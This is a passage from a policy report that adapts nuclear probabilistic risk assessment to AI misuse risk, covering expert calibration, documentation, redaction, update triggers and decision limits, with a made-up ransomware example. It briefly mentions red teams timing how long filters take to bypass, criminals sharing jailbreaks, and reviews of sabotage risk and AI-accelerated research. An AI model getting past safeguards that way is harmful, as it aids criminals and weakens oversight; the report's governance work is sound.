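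The procedure captures only part of the correlation. Once SaferAI has fixed the benchmark score, it draws each factor separately from one expert's answers. If that expert has misjudged what the score implies for real crime, the error affects every answer, but the simulation treats the errors as unrelated, so they can cancel out. Murray and colleagues mention statistical tools that would link the draws but left them out for simplicity. The simulation also covers only uncertainty from lack of knowledge, so it gives a range for the expected yearly damage, not for the damage in any particular year.

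Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk would change if one factor were known, and found that the number of actors, the attempts, the success rate and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty. EPRI, by contrast, expects a few inputs to cause most of the uncertainty in most probabilistic models. If SaferAI's finding holds up, studying one factor will reduce uncertainty less than a nuclear analyst would expect. In the running example with unrelated errors, knowing one of the 1.5s exactly would narrow the interval only from 0.8–9 to about 1–7. Testing an assumption that several factors share would be a better use of money. However, most of the uplift estimates came from AI-simulated experts, which stated their uncertainty less consistently than people did.

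Uncertainty also grew with the AI model's capability in almost every scenario. In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, the estimated probability of extreme outcomes rose as the hypothetical AI model improved, and the mean lay above the 75th percentile of the distribution. The simulated experts' answers showed no such pattern.

The simulation also produced a misleading result that a standard could prevent. In two of the nine scenarios, risk appeared to fall when attackers gained access to the best AI systems of the time. This was partly because the simulated experts expected unreliable tools to slow skilled attackers down. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and narrowing a lopsided range lowers its mean. If the uncertainty around a lognormal estimate shrinks from a factor of five to a factor of two, the mean falls by about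 a third even though the median stays the same. Developers should therefore state uncertainty in the same way with and without the AI model, and explain any difference in width.

### Calibration and disagreement among experts

An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. To reduce overconfidence, SaferAI gave its experts short calibration exercises and asked them for the two ends of each range before their best guess. It also compared the experts with one another, but that comparison can't show whether these steps reduced overconfidence because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a whole panel can agree and still be far from the truth.

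A test with known answers is more informative. A well-calibrated expert's intervals have only about a 1% chance of containing 14 or fewer of 20 true values, so an expert who scores that low is almost certainly overconfident. Ten questions are too few, because even a well-calibrated expert scores seven or fewer about 7% of the time. If the 70% hit rate also applies to the ransomware estimates, a stated factor of two should be widened to a factor of three. The interval for uplift would then run from 0.4 to 18 even if the errors were unrelated, and the mean would rise from 3.5 to 5.3. Overconfidence can distort the estimate nearly as much as ignoring the correlation.

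Good questions for testing experts are hard to find, because skill at general-knowledge questions may not carry over to forecasts about AI and crime. Questions about the unpublished results of uplift trials would be better. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for cyber trials before the results are known, which would give both the experts and the method a track record that others can check.

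When experts disagree, the method used to combine their estimates can change the result. If eight experts estimate an uplift of 2 and a ninth estimates 30, the median is 2 and the mean is 5.1. SaferAI used the median to summarize the first round for discussion, because it limits the influence of outliers, but gave all experts equal weight in the final simulation. Equal weight seems the better default for severe harms, because the outlier may have noticed something the others missed. A developer could give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, but a panel of nine with a short record offers little basis for precise weights.

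A single average hides this disagreement. The two experts above expect $20 million and $112 million of damage a year, an average of $66 million. If the limit were $100 million, the AI model would pass on the average even though one of the two experts expects it to exceed the limit. The person deciding should see both totals and the reasons behind them, since a further test might show who is right.

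An average can also conceal rare, very large losses. Suppose 99 ransomware attacks in 100 cost $500,000 each and the hundredth costs $50.5 million. The mean is $1 million, as in the running example, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will answer $500,000, which halves the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their questions probably miss some of this risk, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, which a simulation designed for that purpose could estimate.

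### Alternative structures and missing scenarios

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that the factors simply multiply. Two other assumptions are at least as plausible, and they change the total even though the evidence about the AI model is the same.

| Assumption about the criminals (made-up figures) | Calculation | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attack more often and also succeed more often | 120 × 15 × 3% × $1 million | $54 million |
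| Groups have limited staff, so they attack more often but no more carefully | 120 × 15 × 2% × $1 million | $36 million |
| Higher income attracts newcomers, and the number of groups doubles | 200 × 15 × 3% × $1 million | $90 million |

Nuclear analysts usually choose one model structure and test whether a reasonable alternative would change the decision. They could instead weight each structure and combine the results, but Drouin and colleagues describe this as unusual outside a few large studies and earthquake analysis. Reporting each structure's results separately is probably more useful for AI too, because any weights would be close to guesses and a single combined number would hide the disagreement between structures.

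However, the nuclear definition of a reasonable alternative would not work for AI. It requires the alternative to have broad acceptance among experts and a technical basis at least as sound as that of the original assumption. Hardly any assumption about AI-assisted crime has broad acceptance, so a developer could reject almost every alternative that a reviewer proposed. Nuclear practice also lets an owner avoid testing alternatives by using a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review and is in wide use. No method for estimating AI uplift yet meets all of those conditions.

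One of EPRI's examples suggests a better rule. An analyst assumes that a component exposed to harsh conditions fails half the time, and a reviewer proposes that it always fails. If the 50% has no clear basis, the analyst should test the reviewer's figure. An AI standard could likewise require a developer to test the worst plausible value of any important assumption that lacks evidence.

For scenarios that a developer has knowingly left out, the nuclear guide distinguishes bounding estimates from merely conservative ones. A bounding estimate must use the worst credible value for both likelihood and outcome. For example, an analyst bounds an operator's chance of failure only by setting it at 1, and a high figure below 1 is merely conservative. A developer that assumed an extreme number of attacks but a typical loss from each should therefore label its estimate conservative. Drouin and colleagues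 add that the other parts of a conservative estimate must be realistic, because an optimistic figure there would cancel the pessimism elsewhere.

No calculation covers scenarios that nobody has imagined. A developer could add a margin for them to its total, but the size of that margin would be a judgment. The developer should report the margin on a separate line so that readers can see how much of the total comes from the risk model.

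### A sample requirement

The version below is an illustration, not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | STATE an upper value for each factor, with the reason for it, and MULTIPLY the upper values. DO NOT reduce the product on the ground that the factors are unlikely to be high together. LIST the assumptions and known omissions, and STATE whether each could make the total too low. |
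| Category II | STATE a distribution for each leading factor, with evidence for its width as well as its center. IDENTIFY factors that share data, tests or experts. CARRY the distributions through to the total twice, with the errors in those factors unrelated and moving together, and USE the higher mean unless separate evidence supports a lower one. REPORT the mean, the median, a 90% interval and each expert's own total. TEST experts on at least 20 questions with known answers. RECALCULATE under at least one alternative to each key assumption. SHOW any margin for missing scenarios separately. |

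In the running example, the Category I bound would be 2.4 × 3 × 3, or 21.6 times the baseline, which is $432 million a year. That equals the top of the interval for errors that move together, so the developer would not need to address correlation. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of exceeding the bound is about 0.2%. The Category II mean would be $120 million, or $70 million if the developer could show that its evidence for the three factors was separate.

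Requiring evidence for the width of uncertainty intervals guards against developers lowering the result by claiming more precision than they have. A developer could cut the mean uplift from 6.0 to 3.0 by claiming to know each factor to within 30% instead of a factor of two, without learning anything new about its AI model. The objection that numerical risk models are falsely precise is strongest in such a case, and a reviewer could answer it by asking how often the developer's earlier intervals contained the true value.

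## What a developer must document when its model is secret

Under the requirements drafted so far, reviewers must check where a success rate came from, how many hours a red team worked and why an expert gave a wide range. They can do this only if the developer has kept records and lets them see those records. A reasonable test for documentation is whether a qualified outsider with access to it could trace each number to its source and repeat the calculation.

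In the ransomware example, where all the numbers are made up, criminals with unrestricted use of the AI model cause 120 × 15 × 3% × $1 million, or $54 million, of damage a year. Anyone can repeat that multiplication, but to trace the 3%, a reviewer has to know which trial it came from, who took part, which version of the AI model they used and how many succeeded. If the trial had found 2.6% and somebody rounded it up to 3%, the total should have been $46.8 million, and nobody could notice the error without the trial's results.

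Errors like this happen, as with the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". METR also objected to that survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. A reader given only a summary percentage could not detect any of these problems.

Repeating a test is harder than repeating a calculation, because an AI model's answers vary from run to run. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 tries, repeating the same test could easily give anything from 18 to 42 successes. The file should therefore state how far a second result may differ from the first before it counts as a contradiction.

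The nuclear standard sets separate documentation requirements for each technical element, which the 2022 edition expanded. A specialist in human error can therefore fail the record of the human-reliability analysis without judging the rest of the PRA. The same division would suit AI, since someone who can judge a biology trial may know little about simulation code.

### What the file must contain

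| Item to record | Reason a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the AI model, its settings and active safeguards | The tested version may differ from the one in use |
| Prompts and tools | An AI model with a web browser or a code editor can do more than the model alone |
| Number of attempts at each task | More attempts give a higher chance of at least one success |
| Effort spent drawing out abilities, in staff hours and computing | A low score may reflect a weak AI model or a hurried test |
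| Excluded data, with reasons | Exclusions can move a score in either direction |
| Experts' reasons as well as their numbers | A new AI model may invalidate the reason behind an old estimate |
| Code, data and assumptions | Without them, nobody can reproduce the total |

Two made-up cases show how much these details matter. In the first, an AI model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt and therefore a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so a developer could correctly report either figure. In the second, a developer tests a model on 40 tasks, drops ten because the software crashed, and reports that the model solved 12 of the remaining 30, or 40%. The score would have been 30% if the model had failed all ten dropped tasks and 55% if it had solved them all.

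### STREAM and three model reports

A detailed reporting standard already exists for one part of this file, the benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the AI model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared its performance with, and how they interpreted the results.

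The last group of requirements goes furthest beyond ordinary reporting. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. A drafting committee could apply all three to risk estimates with almost no changes.

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum version and a full-credit version, which resemble capability categories. However, they measure the detail of the report, not the quality of the test, so a developer could get full credit for reporting on a badly chosen benchmark. STREAM also does not cover the calculation of expected harm.

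*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so it counted 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing fully how testers drew out the AI model's abilities, and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

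Individual tests scored much lower than that combined count. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The highest scores for any single test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

If a developer doesn't document a test's limits, readers can miss a difference between models. On a multiple-choice version of a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, the test's developer, required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the multiple-choice format, and SecureBio published its recommended version only later. But readers had no warning that the easier format might not show a difference.

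These counts are a starting point rather than a measure of compliance, because all three reports came out before STREAM. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most. The three raters had all helped write STREAM. They settled a few disagreements by majority vote and accept that reasonable observers could rate some items differently.

### Trade secrets, hazards and models that disappear

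Developers have good reasons not to publish the whole file. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a full description of how testers got dangerous answers from a model could serve as instructions for doing it again.

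Some hazards require only a small redaction. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI has done. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share details that must stay private with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party.

Hosted AI models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can change or retire them at any time. An outsider who wants to repeat a test a year later may find that the product no longer exists. The product can also change while keeping its name, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards.

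### Three layers of disclosure

A standard could deal with these obstacles by dividing the record into three layers.

| Layer | Readers | Contents | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Totals, ranges, grades, main assumptions and a list of what the developer withheld | The conclusion follows from the published figures | The figures match the records |
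| Confidential file | Reviewers, the developer's board and, in some cases, a regulator | All the items a reviewer needs to trace the numbers | The published figures match the records, and the calculation is repeatable | The records are complete and unaltered |
| Sealed archive | Investigators, after an incident or a dispute | The AI model, the software and safeguards around it, and raw test transcripts | The records have not changed since the sealing date, and the same test gives similar results | The developer sealed every test it ran |

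The first two layers have precedents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes full reports for boards, executives and some regulators, and redacted ones for everyone else. It suggests that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive items, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Reviewers also need their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased AI model, which they discuss by codename.

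The sealed archive would be new, and it would need a safeguard against later changes. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. Any change to the files changes the code, but the code reveals nothing about their contents. The developer could keep the archive, since a copy held elsewhere would give thieves another target. If a tested agent had searched the web, the archive would also need the pages it saw, because the weights alone would not be enough to repeat the test.

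A developer could still run ten tests and seal only the most reassuring one. This would be harder if the developer had to register each test with the reviewer before running it, though staff could always try a test informally first.

### What Anthropic's redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what public readers lose when most of the important evidence stays in the confidential layer. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic.

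They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

Readers can examine part of the basis for this. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From that evidence alone, a reader could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

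METR had much more evidence to work with, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. By his summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers have to take that finding on trust.

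METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. This uncertainty makes trust matter more, because the redactions prevented outsiders from forming a third opinion when one would have been especially useful.

METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This lets readers distinguish the assessment from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside four companies, where METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A standard should require such a statement, because someone who reads only the published pages cannot tell whether a redaction was minor or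 major.

A public summary can also omit uncertainty recorded in the confidential file. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

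The public wording matched the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer should be free to leave evidence out of the public summary, but it should not state a conclusion there more confidently than it does in the file.

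People disagree about how much evidence should be public. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors can copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate, and outsiders can judge how good the evaluators are. She accepts limits, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Readers could therefore follow the reasoning but not repeat the analysis.

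Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Both positions are compatible with a rule that the developer publishes its evidence unless it gives a specific reason to withhold it. The developer should not be the only judge of that reason, since it could use the same redaction to protect a commercial lead or to slow a dangerous race. A reviewer who has seen both the full and redacted versions can state publicly whether the redaction was necessary.

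### A sample requirement for documentation

The high-level requirement would be that each number can be traced and the calculation repeated, so this would apply at both grades. The version below is an illustration, not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | For each number, RECORD the source, the date and the reason for choosing it. For each test, RECORD the version of the AI model, its settings and safeguards, the prompts and tools, the attempts, the effort spent and any excluded data. KEEP the code and assumptions behind each total. PUBLISH the totals with their grades and main assumptions, and LIST what the summary withholds and why. DO NOT state a conclusion more confidently in public than in the file. |
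| Category II | Meet Category I, and KEEP the raw results and transcripts for the leading factors, so that a reviewer can repeat the tests. HAVE an independent reviewer trace every leading number and a random sample of 60 others. PUBLISH the reviewer's statement on whether the redactions were necessary and whether the conclusion depends on withheld evidence. Before release, SEAL the AI model and test records, and PUBLISH their hash. KEEP the archive for at least five years. |

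Checking a random sample keeps the reviewer's work manageable. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario alone, nine experts gave 450 sets of estimates per round, 50 each. If 5% of the numbers in a large file had no traceable source, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Finding one would give the reviewer grounds to demand a wider check. The five-year period is arbitrary, and a committee might prefer to count from the day the developer withdraws the AI model, since some harms are discovered only after people have stopped using it.

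## Keeping a risk model current between releases

A developer's records show what it knew on the day it released an AI model. Within weeks, some of the figures in those records may be wrong because the developer has added a tool, loosened a filter or replaced the model. A standard has to specify which of these changes require new figures and which also require a new review.

### Maintenance and upgrade

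Nuclear practice divides changes to a PRA into maintenance and upgrades. Maintenance keeps the PRA consistent with the plant, for instance by adding a new pump's failure record. An upgrade changes the PRA's methods, scope or capability, and independent peers should review it. The NRC counts four kinds of change as upgrades and treats every other change as maintenance. The examples in the table are only illustrative.

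| Change to the PRA | Example |
|---|---|
| A familiar method, but requirements now apply that earlier reviewers did not check | The owner moves its analysis of operator errors from Category I to Category II |
| A familiar method in a different context | The owner uses its method for control-room errors on crews working after an earthquake |
| An established or already reviewed method that is new to this PRA | The owner adopts a fire method that other plants use |
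| A newly developed method | The owner invents a technique that no plant has used |

A newly developed method needs a review of the method itself, by people with different qualifications. A method that is common in another industry still counts as newly developed if no nuclear plant has used it to meet the standard. By that test, nearly every method in an AI risk model would be newly developed at first.

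The distinction exists because an owner that has passed a peer review has shown that it can apply the methods in its PRA, but not that it can apply methods it adopts later. The size of the change in the result doesn't matter. New generators might halve a plant's estimated risk, but adding them to the model would still be maintenance if the owner used the same method as before.

The distinction took some time to settle. ASME changed both definitions in the 2022 edition to match the ones the NRC had endorsed, and dropped an appendix of examples because a group of reactor owners now covers the subject. AI drafters have no such group, so they should put worked examples in the standard.

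### The four-year rule

American owners with a combined license, which covers both building and running a reactor, must maintain their PRA and also upgrade it every four years until the plant closes permanently. This requirement is in section 50.71(h) of the NRC's regulations, which eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* reproduces as of July 16, 2026. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed standards were in effect one year earlier. By the time an owner applies to renew the license, the PRA must cover all initiating events and operating modes, whether or not a standard exists for them.

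Slow endorsement therefore slows upgrades too. The NRC staff's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), which was not an official position, would have tied upgrades to events instead of a fixed cycle. An owner would have had five years from first loading fuel, or from the endorsement of a new standard, to complete the upgrade.

The rule still had the four-year cycle as of July 2026. NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would amend a different paragraph of section 50.71 without changing the cycle. The cycle may still change, since a May 2025 presidential order gave the agency 18 months to finish revising all its regulations. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a second proposal on reactor licensing and oversight that affects the same part of the rules.

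A four-year update cycle is far too long for frontier AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in use by July 2026, its system card for Fable 5.1 followed in September, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. At one release every two months, a four-year cycle would span about 24 releases. Even Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months, would each span one to three releases. The pace may not last, because the company has since delayed training its next model.

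Peer review can't keep that pace if it starts afresh each time. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took longer than the gap between two of these releases. This is the best argument for using the nuclear distinction in AI. Reviewers could approve a method once for a stated range of AI models, and the developer could then record each new AI model within that range as maintenance.

### What makes an AI risk model stale

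| Change | Example | Figures affected |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Mythos 5.2 replaces Mythos 5 | Nearly all |
| New tool or permission | An agent gains access to the open internet | Scenarios, opportunities, attempts |
| Better ways of drawing out abilities | A new prompting technique lets the same AI model finish more steps of an attack | Uplift |
| Safeguard change | Anthropic cuts Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% | Safeguard effectiveness |
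| Attacker adaptation | Criminals share a jailbreak or switch to an open-weight model | Safeguard effectiveness, baseline |
| Worn-out indicator | AI models solve nearly every task in a benchmark | Every estimate tied to that benchmark |

A nuclear plant changes mostly when its owner changes it. An AI developer likewise knows when it has released a model, added a tool or adjusted a filter, but it may not know that criminals have found a better prompting technique. A standard that required updates to the risk model only after the developer's own actions would miss much of what happens after release. The standard should also require developers to watch published research, incident reports and rival models.

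Saturated indicators are easy to overlook because the calculation still produces a result. In the hypothetical example below, scores on a benchmark rise from near zero to near the maximum within a year. The developer uses a table of expert estimates to convert each score into a success rate for ransomware attacks. To isolate the effect of the scores, the example keeps the number of groups at 120 and the number of attempts at 15 per group.

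| Release | Benchmark score | Estimated success rate | Estimated damage per year | True success rate | True damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 2% | $36 million | 2% | $36 million |
| May | 50% | 2.5% | $45 million | 2.5% | $45 million |
| September | 96% | 3% | $54 million | 3% | $54 million |
| December | 98% | 3% | $54 million | 6% | $108 million |

The December model doubles the damage, but the benchmark score is already near its maximum, so the estimate stays at $54 million. A reader could easily mistake the unchanged estimate for good news. Scores near zero can also miss a change in ability, because a weak model and a somewhat better one may both fail every task. A benchmark that AI models master within a year may therefore be informative for only two or three releases.

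Some real tests are already close to this point. In the simulated network attack that AISI used to assess Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps. Even a much more dangerous model could raise that average by at most 12%.

Once a benchmark is saturated, the risk estimate tied to it is at best a lower bound for any more capable AI model. The developer needs a harder benchmark and new expert estimates to go with it. It should introduce the new benchmark before the old one saturates and run both on the same AI models. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a jump in the risk estimate came from the model or from the change of benchmark.

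### Three events

These examples use the made-up ransomware figures for an AI model without safeguards: 120 groups, 15 attempts each, a 3% success rate and $54 million of damage a year.

After a minor model update, the developer reruns its tests, and the estimated success rate rises from 3% to 3.1%. This raises the total by 3.3%, to $55.8 million. The developer only needs to note the increase in a log and can leave the risk model unchanged. But four such updates would add up to 13%, and a developer that judged each one separately would never recalculate.

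The NRC has a rule for this problem in a different kind of model, one that calculates how hot reactor fuel would get if the plant lost its coolant. A change or error is significant if it moves the peak temperature by more than 50 °F. Smaller changes and errors are also significant if they total more than 50 °F, with decreases added rather than subtracted. A rise of 30 °F and a later fall of 30 °F would count as 60 °F, and so be significant, even though they cancel out. The NRC proposal keeps this rule and would give owners 60 days to report a significant change and propose a schedule for reanalysis.

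An AI standard could set a similar limit of, say, 10% of the total. The fourth update would then trigger maintenance. Test results for AI models are noisy, and the noise adds up under this rule even if nothing has changed, so there will be false alarms. These are tolerable because recalculating with familiar methods takes little work.

**A new agent tool.** The developer lets the AI model log in to customers' servers and run commands there. Criminals who take over a customer's account can now work faster, so attempts per group rise from 15 to 20, which brings the total to $72 million. If the developer measures the rise with a test that reviewers have already accepted, this part is maintenance.

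The tool also lets the agent damage a server without a criminal's involvement, a risk that the ransomware scenario doesn't cover. The requirements on propensity therefore apply where they did not before, which makes the change an upgrade under the nuclear test, though only for the scenarios that the tool affects. The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect on risk, as AISI's July exercise showed with a setting as routine as an open internet connection.

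**A major new model.** By the strict nuclear test, a new model could count as maintenance even if the risk tripled, as long as the methods stayed the same. But the methods will often stop working. Suppose the new model completes all 40 tasks of the developer's benchmark. The experts' table stops at 40, so any estimate for this model is an extrapolation that nobody has reviewed. Trials with the old model also no longer apply if the new one does better at the steps where participants failed, and abilities that the old model lacked may make new scenarios possible. The developer should treat this change as an upgrade.

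A new model that completed 30 of the 40 tasks would be harder to classify. If reviewers had approved the table for the whole range and a fresh search found no new scenarios, the developer could enter the new figures as maintenance. The developer should have to show that the change qualifies as maintenance, because that classification lets the developer avoid a review.

### Expiry dates and margins

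Event triggers fail when nobody notices the event, so each estimate also needs an expiry date. The period should start when the developer ran the tests, not when it published the result, because results may already be old when published. Under the eCFR text of the NRC's rule for a plant's main safety report, for example, an update may leave out the last six months of changes, and the next update may come 24 months later. By then, the newest information in the report can be 30 months old.

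A developer can also add a margin for the change it expects before the expiry date. With safeguards that remove 80% of the added damage, the AI model in the running example still adds $6.8 million in damage a year. Suppose this figure doubles every six months, as the developer adds tools and criminals learn to use them. An estimate that has to last six months should then allow for $13.6 million. If the tests were already two months old at publication, it should allow for $17.1 million.

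The growth rate can also go out of date. Since October 2025, Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If growth in the added damage sped up by the same factor, the damage would reach about $39 million after the same eight months, more than twice what the margin allowed for. Developers should therefore base margins on their most recent rate of progress and shorten the expiry period when that rate is rising.

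Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates the problem of a conclusion close to a limit. METR's review found that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's figure for one leading indicator was 1.97, so a rise of less than 2% would have reached the factor of 2 that Anthropic had publicly ruled out.

An expiry date could have limited how long people relied on Anthropic's estimate in the August report, but it would not have corrected the estimate, which by METR's account was too low from the start. An estimate should expire sooner the closer it is to a limit that matters for a decision.

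### Automatic recalculation

Developers could update some figures continuously. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. It borrows from the self-driving car industry, where engineers write safety arguments in a form that software can check, and attach indicators with preset limits to the claims. When an indicator crosses its limit, the system flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide how to revise them. The paper demonstrates the approach on a safety case template for offensive cyber abilities.

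In the ransomware example, a weekly test might measure how long a red team needs to get past the filters. If the time fell by half, the software would recalculate the credit for safeguards and alert whoever relies on the total. Updating this way is much faster than waiting for the next report, and it suits maintenance well because the method stays the same.

Automatic recalculation doesn't suit upgrades. Software that recalculates a total cannot detect a missing scenario, and if it relied on a benchmark that was no longer informative, it would report $54 million every week while the true figure doubled. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument has to be correct. Frequent updates could do harm if readers took a recent date as a sign of quality, so each total should show the dates of both its last peer review and its last recalculation.

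### A sample requirement for updating

The version below is an illustration, not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | LOG every change to the AI model, its tools, permissions and safeguards, and every outside development that could raise an estimate. RECALCULATE when the logged changes add up to more than 10% of the total, counting increases and decreases alike. TREAT a major new model, or a tool that opens a new scenario, as an upgrade unless the reviewed methods demonstrably cover it. STATE the date of the oldest test behind each leading number, and SET an expiry date no more than six months after it. |
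| Category II | Meet Category I, and LINK each leading number to a measurement that the developer repeats at least monthly. ADD a margin for the change expected before expiry, based on the most recent rate of progress. REPLACE a benchmark before AI models solve 80% of its tasks, and RUN the old and new versions on at least two of the same models. OBTAIN a peer review of each upgrade before relying on it. After expiry, USE Category I values until new evidence is ready. |

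The 10%, 80% and six-month limits are arbitrary, and trying them in practice might show that they trigger too much work or too little. Laboratory trials are too slow for the monthly rule, so the developer would have to repeat a quicker test between them.

Returning to Category I when evidence expires gives developers a reason to renew it on time. In the running example, the Category II mean without safeguards is $120 million a year if the errors move together, while the Category I bound is $432 million. A developer whose evidence lapsed would have to use the higher figure until it tested again.

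## Matching the grade of rigor to the decision

In the ransomware example, whose numbers are all made up, the Category I bound for an AI model without safeguards is $432 million of damage a year. A developer can produce that figure without running a trial. Whether it is good enough depends on what the developer wants to do next, so a standard needs a rule that links decisions to grades.

A developer should have stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, when the estimate is close to the limit, when the decision depends more on the estimate than on other protections, and when nobody can undo the decision. Suppose an AI model adds $100 million of damage a year, not the $34 million its developer estimated. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and notices the error after six months, it can withdraw the model and stop the damage at $50 million. If it has published the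 weights and criminals use them for five years, the damage reaches $500 million.

### Limits on small increases in nuclear risk

Nuclear practice already contains most of this rule. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) applies when a plant owner asks to change something its license covers. It sets limits for core damage and for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

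| Increase in core-damage accidents per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, normally without a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter. The made-up plant used earlier to explain the categories had a total of 300 accidents per million years at Category I and about 100 at Category II. If its owner proposed a change that added 0.5, the NRC would consider it with either model, though a total of 300 might lead it to ask why the owner wasn't reducing the risk. A change that added 3 would fail with the Category I model and be right at the limit with the Category II model. The NRC expects more detail the closer a result comes to a limit.

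When risk is far below a limit, a simple bounding analysis may be enough. If a change clearly reduces risk, the owner doesn't have to calculate total risk. The demands on the PRA also grow with how much the decision depends on it, so an owner can reduce them by relying on traditional engineering arguments or by adding protections.

The NRC describes the lines between the regions as intentionally blurry and the PRA results as "one input into the decisionmaking". A change can meet the numerical limits and still fail because it weakens a layer of protection. An owner that bundles several changes also should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst steam-generator tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. An AI standard could use the same rule to stop a developer from offsetting a higher risk of ransomware with a lower risk of an exotic attack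 that nobody can estimate well.

Who makes the decision matters too. Under a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, owners could use risk estimates to approve some changes themselves, but the increase in core damage frequency would have to stay below 0.5 per million reactor-years, half the lowest limit in the table. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the approach but warns that owners would have little guidance on judging whether enough layers of protection and safety margin remain. NRC staff currently check owners' judgments on this. AI developers approve most of their own releases, which is a good reason to set a stricter limit wherever no outsider reviews the decision.

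### Special requirements for each use

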